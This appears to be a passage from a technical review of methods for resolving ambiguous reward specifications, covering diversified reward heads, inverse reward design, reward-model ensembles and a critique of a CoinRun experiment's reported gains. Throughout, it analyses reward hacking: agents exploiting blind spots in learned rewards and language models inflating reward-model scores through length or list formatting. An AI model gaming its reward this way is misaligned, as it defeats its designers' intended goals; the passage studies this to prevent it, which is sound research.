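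An experimenter can easily rebalance the labelled frames by repeating the rewarded ones until they fill half of each batch, but the heads then overestimate how common rewards are. If 1% of frames earn reward, training on equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded frames multiplies the predicted odds of reward by 99, so a frame that should get a probability of 5% gets about 84%. An agent that trains on these uncorrected heads would collect reward for many ordinary frames. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 corrects the overestimate on the labelled levels.

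Nobody knows in advance which unlabelled frames to repeat. One option is to keep only frames to which at least one head gives a fairly high probability of reward. If this reduced the 2,500 frames to 150 and kept all 15 conflicts, the mix rate would rise to 10%. But the heads' predictions would then determine their training data. If both heads failed to detect the coin on ledges at first, the filter would discard the frames that could train one of them to detect it there.

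The expected label frequencies in DivDis's regulariser also need to be set carefully. Leaving them at 50% each would penalise the correct coin head by about 0.66 nats. Setting them to the true frequencies requires estimating how often the explorer meets the intended goal, and the wall head needs a different estimate.

A lower bound for ACE avoids false disagreements but makes training depend on very few frames. At 0.006 there are only 15 pseudo-labelled frames, so a handful of explosions or odd-looking monsters could lead a head to learn the wrong feature. Batches must also be much larger, because it takes about 500 frames to have a 95% chance of including even one conflict. The validation method that Daniels and colleagues use to choose the bound also becomes less reliable, since 500 held-out frames would contain about three conflicts.

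The alternative is to send the explorer to more informative places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do something similar when they search for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An experimenter who doesn't have the true reward could use one reward head in place of $R$ and search for levels where an agent trained on the other head does badly. This search would find conflicts between the heads, including conflicts caused by smoke, shadows or other irrelevant features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as underspecified in rare distinguishing levels.

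Chen and colleagues' method picks the recorded episode whose place in a ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model, then asks a person to rank it. In six small grid tasks with five seeds each, it usually earned a higher mean return than standard preference learning, such as 17.7 compared with 8.7 in a task with lava. However, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as "not particularly strong", and two other active methods often did no better than the standard one. Choosing among recorded episodes cannot help if none of them shows the conflict.

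Exploration could also aim for variety among successful episodes. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) trained a system to write programs that answer questions about tables. A program that looks up the most gold medals may answer a question about silver medals correctly by accident. They first collected as many different successful programs as possible, using an objective that spreads probability over all the successes found so far, and only later tried to discount the accidental ones. The first stage generally found many more successes than ordinary reward maximisation did. Exploration for reward heads could use the same two stages, since the explorer need not know which successes were intended. But this objective requires a success signal, which the unlabelled levels don't provide, and in the labelled levels every success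 satisfies both goals.

Someone who knows the game could write a script that visits coins and walls. This would produce excellent data for testing the loss, but it would be a less convincing test of the whole method, because the designer, rather than the explorer, would have chosen which two things to compare.

### Rewards, values and policies

A head could represent a reward function, a value function, which estimates future reward as the critic does, or a policy. The labelled data takes a different form for each, and the heads can disagree for different harmless reasons.

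| What each head represents | Training signal in the labelled levels | Why heads may disagree without having different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Whether a moment earned reward | They pay for the same goal at different moments |
| Value function | How much reward followed a moment | They predict different future behaviour |
| Policy | Total reward of each episode | They take different routes, or one plays badly |

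Value heads would ease the shortage of rewarded frames. With a discount factor of 0.99, a frame 50 steps before the coin has a value of about 0.61, so nearly every frame in a successful episode has a useful label. However, a value also depends on what the agent will do next. If a coin lies on a ledge and the agent always runs past it, the correct value for that agent is low even under the intended reward. Two value heads may therefore give different outputs because they predict different behavior, even if they represent the same goal.

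Policy heads show directly whether the hypotheses lead to different behaviour, but they take a lot of training because each has to learn to play the game. Two policies can also easily act differently for no interesting reason. For example, one could jump over a monster while the other waits for it to pass, or one could walk into the lava in every unlabelled level.

Reward heads can differ just as harmlessly. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states in which the episode has ended, and define

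$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the same. If $\Phi$ is higher near the coin, $R_2$ rewards the agent for each step towards the coin and penalises it for each step away. $R_1$ may reward the agent only for reaching the coin. The two rewards differ on almost every frame, but an agent that maximised either would behave the same way.

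*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact condition for two rewards to share the same optimal actions everywhere. They do so if and only if an "optimality-preserving transformation" links them. As Skalse and colleagues define it, this requires a function $\Psi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. In effect, $\Psi$ is a new value function under which the old best actions remain the best ones.

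In the illustrative data, by contrast, the coin reward and the wall reward agree on 99.4% of frames but send the agent to different places. How often two reward heads disagree is therefore a poor predictor of how differently their agents will behave. Comparing the best policies, as in the definition of a distinguishing level, avoids this problem but requires training an agent on each reward head.

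Two heads can satisfy a diversity loss by differing only in timing, without learning different concepts. Suppose that in the unlabelled levels one head predicts reward when the agent touches the coin and the other predicts it one frame earlier. With 15 coins in 2,500 frames, the heads never predict reward on the same frame, and their mutual information is about 0.00004 nats. DivDis would treat them as practically independent, although an agent trained on either would head for the coin.

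Skalse and colleagues also rank these objects by how much they reveal about the underlying reward. A Q-function, which gives the expected return after each possible action, reveals more than an optimal policy and less than the reward itself. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for reaching A and 0 for B, and a second gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Both have the same average, so they produce the same Q-function. In a new environment where the action always leads to A, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

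They prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old Q-function perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. The result requires that rewards can vary with the next state. This is a reason to prefer reward heads over value heads when the new levels work differently, provided the reward labels cover the relevant moments. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this kind of ambiguity, which researchers already knew from trying to infer rewards from behaviour.

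### Diversify and Conquer

*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) also applied the DivDis loss to reinforcement learning, in the same year as the CoinRun paper, but used disagreement between heads to help an agent explore. The agent receives a few examples of states it should reach and no reward from the environment. The difficulty is finding a way to those states through a maze or around an obstacle.

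They train a network with two heads. The examples of desired states have the label 1, and states the agent has already visited have the label 0. The unlabelled data are points drawn uniformly from the whole state space. A mutual-information penalty makes the heads disagree on these points, while the labels keep them in agreement near visited states and desired ones. The method then averages the heads:

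$$p(s;g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i(s;g),$$

where $N$ is the number of heads and $f_i(s;g)$ is head $i$'s estimate that state $s$ matches the desired state $g$. The average is near 0 in familiar territory and near 1 at the desired state. Where one head predicts 0 and the other 1, it is 0.5, which marks the area as unexplored.

The program uses these averages to build a curriculum, a series of intermediate goals that move towards the final ones. It searches the visited states for those whose scores are closest to the score of a desired state. Early on, these states are at the edge of the explored area. A matching algorithm assigns a separate intermediate goal to each desired state. Without this matching, and without heads that take $g$ as an input, the agent could stop searching after it found the first desired state. The average also serves as the agent's reward.

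Cho and colleagues tested the method in three mazes, a walking task with a simulated four-legged "ant", and two tasks in which a robot arm moves a peg around or over a wall. They compared the method with six other curriculum methods, using five seeds. Only theirs consistently and quickly reached the desired states, and some of the others never succeeded. Changing the number of heads or the weight on disagreement made little difference except at extreme values. Replacing the averaged reward with a sparse one hurt performance in tasks with complex movement, and removing the curriculum hurt it in mazes with complex layouts.

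These results show that training with a DivDis-style loss on an agent's constantly changing experience can produce a reward that the agent can use. Drawing the unlabelled points from the whole state space also avoids the dependence on exploration, because the heads can disagree about places the agent has never been. This sampling is possible when a state is a pair of coordinates with known limits. But random pixels almost never form a valid CoinRun frame, and Cho and colleagues say their method would be difficult to scale to images. A CoinRun experimenter with control of the game could get closer to uniform coverage by starting the agent at random places in each level.

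The experiments do not test whether the method can separate an intended goal from a proxy. Every task specifies its goal by location, and none includes a second goal that earns the same reward in training but diverges from the intended one later. A label of 0 means that the agent has visited a state, whether or not the state is worth visiting. The heads never represent competing hypotheses about what the designer wants, and the method averages them instead of selecting one.

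## Choosing among reward heads and training an agent on them

Cho and colleagues averaged their reward heads to find unexplored places. When the heads represent rival goals, a person can instead choose one by judging a few example states, which a program can select by finding where the heads differ most. If nobody is available to judge, the agent can maximise the average of the heads or plan for the worst case.

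### Asking a person

Armstrong and colleagues propose showing a person two images from the new levels, one that the first head scores highly and one that the second head does. The person picks the image that shows the behaviour worth rewarding. That choice gives one bit of information, enough to choose between two heads.

A high score alone doesn't make an image useful. A coin beside the end wall would score highly with both heads and settle nothing. The best image for head 1 is one that it scores highly and head 2 does not, which means maximising

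$$p_1(1\mid x)\,\big[1-p_2(1\mid x)\big].$$

ACE already calculates this number when it ranks images for a disagreement group.

With more heads, the best question is one that divides them evenly. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores a question about two recorded movements by

$$\frac{4\,n^+n^-}{N^2},$$

where $n^+$ of the $N$ candidate rewards favour one movement and $n^-$ favour the other. The score is 0 if all the candidates agree and 1 if they split evenly. A person answers only questions that score above a threshold. Each answer to an evenly split question eliminates half the candidates, so 16 heads would need at least four answers.

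Large disagreements are not always worth asking about, since two heads may differ only in when they reward the same coin. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles on language models and found that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Those ensembles were not trained to disagree, so the result may not carry over to DivDis or ACE.

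Knowing in advance which part of the reward is uncertain can help. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts with a prediction of which features the existing information leaves underspecified, then asks about those features. Its largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in the Stove task with two underspecified features. When the prediction was wrong, the method started at a disadvantage because it had set aside good information about a feature that was already settled.

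The person should also be able to answer "neither". Otherwise, if one head has learned the wall and the other has learned a patch of smoke, the person would have to choose a wrong one. Short videos of agents trained on each head would make such mistakes easier to spot, but would require training an agent for every head.

### Averaging the heads

Armstrong and colleagues call an agent that maximises the average of the two heads "prudent". Because expected return is a sum, averaging the rewards is the same as averaging the returns:

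$$V^{(R_0+R_1)/2}(\pi)=\tfrac12V^{R_0}(\pi)+\tfrac12V^{R_1}(\pi).$$

The prudent agent is therefore an ordinary agent with one combined reward. It is not particularly risk-averse, and it satisfies both goals only when that earns more reward than pursuing one of them.

Suppose the coin is 10 steps from the start and the wall is 30 steps away in the same direction, so going back from the wall to the coin takes 20 steps. Each head gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches its object, and the discount factor is 0.99. The coin is then worth $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$ if the agent goes to it first, but $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$ if the agent visits the wall first.

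| Route | Return under the coin reward | Return under the wall reward | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin, which ends the level | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Go to the wall and stay there | 0 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Go to the wall, then return for the coin | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Take the coin, then go to the wall (if the level continues) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

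If taking the coin ends the level, the prudent agent does best by running past the coin, touching the wall and coming back for it. If the level continues, the agent should take the coin on the way to the wall. The standard game ends when the agent takes the coin, but it is unclear whether Armstrong and colleagues kept this rule, because they mention only collisions and the thousandth time step as endings. One of their examples suggests that they did. In it, the agent jumps to a coin near some monsters, and they explain that the monsters no longer matter once the agent has the reward.

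The long route is less attractive if the agent might die on the way. Passing the coin adds two stretches of 20 steps, one to the wall and one back. Let $s$ be the chance of surviving each stretch, and let $x=0.99^{20}s$. Going to the wall first is better only if

$$x+x^2>1,$$

which requires $x$ to be above about 0.62 and $s$ above about 0.76. An agent with a lower chance of survival should take the coin immediately, even though its reward function is the same. Two prudent agents could therefore behave differently just because one is better at dodging monsters.

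The scale of the rewards also affects which stop the agent should make first. If the coin head gives 1 at the coin and the wall head gives only 0.4 at a wall with no coin beside it, the two routes are almost equally good, and any lower output at the wall makes the coin the better first stop. This could easily happen because every wall in the labelled levels had a coin next to it, so the wall head might give a bare wall a lower probability. Unequal weights have a similar effect. With both rewards at full scale, the agent should take the coin first if the coin head has more than about 71% of the weight.

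A more serious problem arises if the wall head gives its reward at every step instead of once. Standing at the wall would then be worth about 37 in the average, far more than any route that ends with the coin, so the agent would stay there. To prevent this, an experimenter could record whether each head has already given its reward in the current episode.

Armstrong and colleagues' prudent agent took the coin 65.42% of the time, compared with 71.70% for the agent trained on the head a person had selected. The example shows that deaths and delays on the way to the wall could cause a gap like this even if both heads were perfect.

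### Inverse reward design and the worst case

An earlier Bayesian method led to the same choice between averaging and caution. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, a robot's designer thinks about dirt, grass and a target but forgets lava. The designed reward works well in training because the training environment has no lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot should consider both rewards.

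They describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and a reward function by a weight for each feature. Let $\tilde w$ be the designed weights, $w^*$ the true ones, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the trajectories that the designed reward produces in the training environment $\tilde M$. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

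where a larger $\beta$ represents a more competent designer. In words, designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by what they really want. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up how well every other possible design would have done. Calculating it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each design, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. No training trajectory crosses lava, so the designed reward provides no evidence about lava's weight, and that weight keeps its prior distribution.

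They tested the method in a small grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. In one version, two sensors identified the terrain equally well in training, but lava in the test looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. This is the same problem as the coin and the wall. A robot that followed the designed reward literally often went to the lava, while one that combined the inferred distribution with cautious planning usually went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method also helped when the robot received 50 raw numbers per square instead of terrain labels. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted the lava squares into the familiar terrain types.

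Inverse reward design needs no unlabelled data to form its hypotheses, but the designer has to supply the features, and the true reward must be close to some weighted sum of them. Armstrong's project outline ruled out such methods. Multiple-hypothesis training is meant to discover the features, but it produces only a few candidates and doesn't assign them probabilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because planning with the average reward ignores the uncertainty they had worked to calculate. Their robot instead maximises the worst case over a sample of possible rewards. They compared two versions:

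$$\max_\xi\,\min_i\sum_t R_i(x_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\xi\sum_t\min_i R_i(x_t),$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory. The first finds the single reward function under which the whole trajectory does worst. The second can use a different reward function at every step, which makes it more cautious. It worked better in the grid world, because one sampled reward that penalised lava was enough to keep the robot away from it.

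In CoinRun, the step-by-step version would fail when the coin is away from the wall, because no step earns reward from both heads. The minimum is then always zero, and the agent has nothing to learn from. The lava robot could look for a target that both sensors recognised, but these levels contain no such place. The whole-trajectory version does provide a signal, and it favours the trip to the wall and back, as the last column of the table shows. It would favour that trip over taking the coin directly however dangerous the trip was, because taking the coin directly always scores zero under the wall reward. It would also fail if one head never predicted reward in the new levels, because every trajectory would then have a worst case of zero.

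The worst case also depends on where each reward function's zero is set. Adding a constant to one function doesn't change which fixed-length trajectory is best under it, but can change which function gives the lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. Their robot did best when they set the value of its average training behaviour to zero under every candidate. They also tried the starting state as the reference point, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very uncertain.

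The worst case can also be measured by regret, the shortfall from the best return available under each reward. In the example, taking the coin immediately gives up 0.74 if the wall was the goal, while going to the wall first gives up 0.30 if the coin was. Going to the wall first therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, but a dangerous trip can now reverse the choice, at the same 76% chance of survival as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimising worst-case expected regret prevents goal misgeneralization in their setting, even when training is only approximately optimal. However, their worst case is over levels with a known reward, so the proof doesn't cover a worst case over reward heads.

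Caution makes an agent miss some good outcomes, whichever reference point it uses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that using the distribution over reward functions well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

### An agent seeks out its reward's mistakes

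Training an agent on a reward head changes how often the head's mistakes occur, because the agent learns to reach the states that the head scores highest. A head that is wrong on one frame in 10,000 would have excellent accuracy on a fixed data set. But if that frame shows a corner where the agent can stand and collect reward, the agent may spend most of each episode there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a policy that maximises predicted return can find and exploit blind spots in a learned model of an environment.

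Even tiny errors can matter if they occur on every frame. Suppose a head correctly gives the coin a reward of 1 but gives each ordinary frame a reward of $c$ instead of 0, and taking the coin ends the level. An agent that avoids the coin and stays alive collects about

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

This exceeds the value of taking the coin whenever $c>1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.01. A head that gives every ordinary frame a 2% probability of reward would be a nearly perfect classifier, but the best policy under it would be to avoid the coin until time ran out. Subtracting the head's typical output on unrewarded frames, or rounding low outputs down to zero, would remove this incentive.

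Selection alone can turn harmless random errors into overestimates. Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of $K$ options, and the scoring errors average zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overestimate for the chosen option is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log K},$$

provided that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For 32 options this is about $2.6\sigma$, and for a million about $5.3\sigma$. A classifier with the same errors would have an average error of zero on a fixed data set of any size.

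### Training new agents on a learned reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested how well learned rewards work for training a new agent. They first trained a "sampler" agent together with a reward model, which learned from comparisons between pieces of the sampler's behaviour. They used a known true reward to decide which piece was better. They then froze the reward model, trained a new "relearner" agent on it from scratch, and scored the new agent with the true reward.

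In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, and five relearners per model. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners. They suggest that the well-trained samplers mostly showed good running, so the comparisons contained little information about the clumsy movements a new agent makes, but they did not test this explanation separately. The effect did not appear in a small grid world.

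The CoinRun method follows a similar order, since the heads learn from recorded frames before the agent trains on the selected head. The agent already knows how to play, which should help with the early stage that caused trouble in HalfCheetah. But it will visit places that the recorded frames don't cover, because the explorer saved only the first 50 steps in each new level, while an agent trained on the selected head can run for 1,000.

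McKinney and colleagues also tried averaging five reward models. They used a grid world of two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in one room and the training data included little of the other. Single reward models sometimes gave falsely high rewards in the unfamiliar room, and relearners did substantially worse than their samplers almost as often as they did substantially better. With the average of five models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler across 20 seeds. The five models had different random errors, so averaging reduced the highest false rewards.

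They normalised each model's output before averaging, which is harder to do safely with CoinRun heads because dividing a rare reward by its standard deviation makes it larger. If the coin head gave reward on 15 of 10,000 frames and the wall head on 30, the coin head would get about 1.4 times the wall head's weight just because its reward is rarer. Normalising would also amplify the noise of a head that hardly ever predicted reward.

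### Larger ensembles of reward models

Most of the evidence on whether ensembles stop this kind of exploitation comes from work on language models. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested ensembles of such reward models on two summarisation tasks and a dialogue task.

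They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built ensembles of five. The models in a "finetune ensemble" shared the same pretraining, while those in a "pretrain ensemble" did not.

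The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but could disagree considerably about the answers that optimisation selected. On the preference-based tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time when each picked the best of 16. In one test, the reward models picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether each choice beat the original system's output. On average, summaries chosen by the largest single models won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 90% for pretrain ensembles.

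The method of combining the scores made little difference. The simple mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Eisenstein and colleagues had to change the training loss to make the minimum meaningful, because a model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a question without changing its predictions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same missing reference point.

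Ensembles did not stop the exploitation. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length on one task, while on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores could not reduce them.

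These models were small by current standards, but newer experiments show the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average judgement of the model itself and three others from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single judge, but did not prevent accuracy from falling.

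Afrin and Shihab found a modest benefit from combining judges in a more controlled test. They formed every possible panel from five judges (31 in all) and used each to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 320 mathematics problems. With all five judges, the chosen answer was correct about 2.8 percentage points more often than with one judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the scores of the chosen answers were less inflated. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging them. The answers came from a very small model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the size of the benefit may not generalise.

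None of these ensembles used a disagreement loss on unlabelled data, so the results don't directly test diversified reward heads. They are a reason for caution about relying on ordinary variation among ensemble members.

A shared network saves space, but it can also limit how much its heads differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models took about 90 gigabytes, while ten heads on one model took 9.34 gigabytes but had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that ensembles with small trainable changes throughout the network resisted exploitation better than ensembles of simple heads.

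*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines a related problem in a simulator that predicts a robot's movements. Five predictors shared one network, so they could disagree only about information that the network had kept. Their disagreement ranked the errors well but greatly understated their size. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the expected 68%. This was partly because the program gave every predictor the group's average forecast as its next input. Letting each predictor continue from its own forecast raised the share to 33%. DivDis avoids the limit on what the heads can disagree about because it updates the whole network, which can then learn to represent a second feature if the heads need it to disagree.

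### When disagreement is the point

Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and many methods subtract a penalty when the members disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a standard version, which rewards the agent with

$$\bar R(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x)\big],$$

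where $\bar R$ is the mean and $\lambda$ the weight on the variance. The idea is that a high score from one member and low scores from the rest probably means that the one is mistaken.

With a coin head and a wall head, this penalty would discourage the intended goal. At a coin away from the wall, the heads give 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The reward for taking the coin is then zero with $\lambda=2$ and negative with a larger $\lambda$. The heads disagree because the labels left the goal ambiguous, and penalising that disagreement would discourage the agent from pursuing either goal. To get both kinds of protection, one could train several copies of each head, choose between the coin group and the wall group with a person's help, and apply the penalty only within the chosen group.

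### Errors that every head shares

No comparison between heads can reveal a mistake that they all make. Let $q(x)$ be the true reward for a state and $e_i(x)$ the error of head $i$, so that its output is $q(x)+e_i(x)$. Now add any amount $h(x)$ to the true reward and subtract it from every error:

$$\big[q(x)+h(x)\big]+\big[e_i(x)-h(x)\big]=q(x)+e_i(x).$$

If all the reward heads give 0.9 to a burning torch, torches may really be rewarded or every head may be wrong about them, and the outputs would be the same in either case. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that judges' scores alone cannot identify a shared error. Detecting one requires outside information, such as a person's answer or the true reward, or a further assumption about the errors.

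Extra heads help less when their errors are partly shared, just as extra frames help less when they come from the same level and resemble each other, and the same formula applies. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

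Taking the worst case has the same weakness, since it prevents an overestimate only if at least one head doesn't overrate the state. Searching for disagreement can find states that only some heads overrate. *Adv-RM*, a 2025 method summarised in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not. A CoinRun experimenter could similarly train an agent to find states where two copies of the coin head disagree. The agent would find a corner that only one copy overrates, but would miss a torch that both overrate.

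### Refreshing the heads during training

An experimenter could also retrain the heads as the agent explores, so that they learn from the states it now visits. This would help when conflicts are rare. In the earlier illustration, the explorer touched a displaced coin in 15 of 2,500 frames, a mix rate of 0.6%. An agent that had begun to seek coins and touched a displaced one every 40 steps would raise the mix rate to 2.5%, or 250 of 10,000 frames.

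Each refresh requires training the heads again, possibly several times if the experimenter searches for a new ACE bound. Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent for 100,000 steps on the selected head. Refreshing after every 10,000 steps would mean nine refreshes, and trying ten bounds each time would mean 90 extra training runs for the heads. The heads could also swap roles, with the former coin head learning the wall, so a person would need to check the selection after each refresh and give about ten answers instead of one.

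The agent also has to adapt to a reward that keeps changing. Its critic learned values under the old head, and any stored rewards will be out of date. McKinney and colleagues recalculated the rewards of all stored transitions after each update. Their HalfCheetah experiments spread the 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds of 40. A known reward function answered them, but a person taking ten seconds for each would need about five and a half hours in total.

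Theory offers little reassurance about this back-and-forth. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit on overestimates to searches that adjust to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved after each adjustment. They say the result does not cover a policy and an evaluator that keep changing together.

Updating the reward heads with unlabelled frames cannot reliably correct an error they all share. If the agent stands beside a torch to which every head assigns too much reward, it will collect thousands of unlabelled images of the torch. The disagreement loss might change one head's prediction, but there would be no way to tell from the data which head was right. Finding out requires a new label, either from a person who reviews the agent's behaviour during training or from an expert the agent can consult after deployment.

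## The CoinRun experiment with ACE

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues carried out the whole procedure in one game, from ambiguous training levels to an agent trained on a selected reward head. That agent took the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for a standard agent. The difference is much too large to come from the choice of test levels, but the experiment lacked the controls needed to tell how much of it came from learning the intended goal.

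### The procedure

The experiment began with a standard agent, which trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. Langosco and colleagues had used the same numbers of steps and levels.

An agent then explored 50 unlabelled levels with randomly placed coins, for 50 steps each. It moved mainly to the right and received no reward. This gave at most 2,500 steps of new data, and the agent could touch a displaced coin only if it lay on the agent's path near the start of a level. Based on the earlier calculation with rare rewards, the heads may have had very few useful frames to learn from.

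ACE trained two reward hypotheses on the labelled and unlabelled data. Their input was two frames and an action bar. In the new levels, one hypothesis rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.

A person chose between the hypotheses by comparing one high-scoring image from each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in unlabelled levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward function. The prudent agent trained on the average of the two hypotheses instead.

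Those 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the standard agent's training. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned in batches of 16,384 steps. If Armstrong and colleagues kept that setting, their agent changed its behaviour after about six batches. This is far too little training to learn the game from scratch, so the agent must have reused skills it already had. Because the training was so short, continuing it might also have raised the agent's score.

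Finally, they tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. They also tested a baseline that ignores the screen and alternates at random between moving right and jumping right.

| Agent | Coin rate | Points above the baseline | Margin relative to the standard agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement (baseline) | 55.50% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 1 |
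| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 2.7 |
| Agent trained on the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 | 4.5 |

### The "more than four-fold" improvement

When Armstrong and colleagues announced the result online, they reported that one human choice more than quadrupled the standard agent's advantage over the baseline. The calculation behind this is

$$\frac{71.70-55.50}{59.13-55.50}=\frac{16.20}{3.63}\approx4.5.$$

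The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the standard agent's score because that score, the denominator, is so small. The improvement would have been 3.5-fold if the standard agent had scored one point higher and 6.2-fold if it had scored one point lower. A rise of 0.42 points would have brought the ratio down to 4.

Random variation between test levels could account for a change of that size. For a rate near 60%, the standard error over 50,000 levels is

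$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50{,}000}}\approx0.0022,$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. If each agent's test levels were drawn independently, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 3.8 to 5.1. Testing every agent on the same levels would probably narrow it.

It is also unclear what the ratio measures. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent beat the baseline because it avoided monsters and lava better. Since agents that survive longer also touch more coins by accident, the denominator may measure only survival, while the numerator measures both survival and pursuit of coins.

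A direct comparison of the two trained agents is easier to interpret. The agent trained on the chosen hypothesis collected the coin 12.57 percentage points more often than the standard agent, which missed it in 40.87% of levels. The method therefore eliminated about 31% of the misses. If coins had no effect on the standard agent's route and the two agents survived equally well, this would also be the share of off-route coins that the new agent detoured to collect. For the prudent agent, the same calculation gives 15%.

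Half of the 12.57-point gain depended on the person. The prudent agent scored 6.29 points more than the standard agent, and the human choice added another 6.28. Someone who picked one of the two hypotheses at random could expect much the same result as the prudent agent. If an agent trained on the "right end" hypothesis took coins as often as the standard agent did, the average over the two possible picks would be

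$$\frac{71.70+59.13}{2}\approx65.4\%.$$

The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that averaging the rewards yielded no more coins, on average, than guessing between them would have. Averaging does avoid the risk of choosing entirely the wrong goal.

### Variation between training runs

The 12.57-point difference is about 40 times its standard error, so more test levels would add almost no information. But this calculation treats each agent as fixed. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much the coin rates would change if they repeated the training with new random seeds.

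Such a change could arise at several stages. A different explorer might touch more coins or none, and the heads' initial disagreements, to which ACE is sensitive, might differ. The final agent might also learn more or less from the same reward in 100,000 steps. The standard agent is probably the most predictable part of the experiment, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agents consistently ran right across several seeds. Agents in other settings may not be as consistent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents show.

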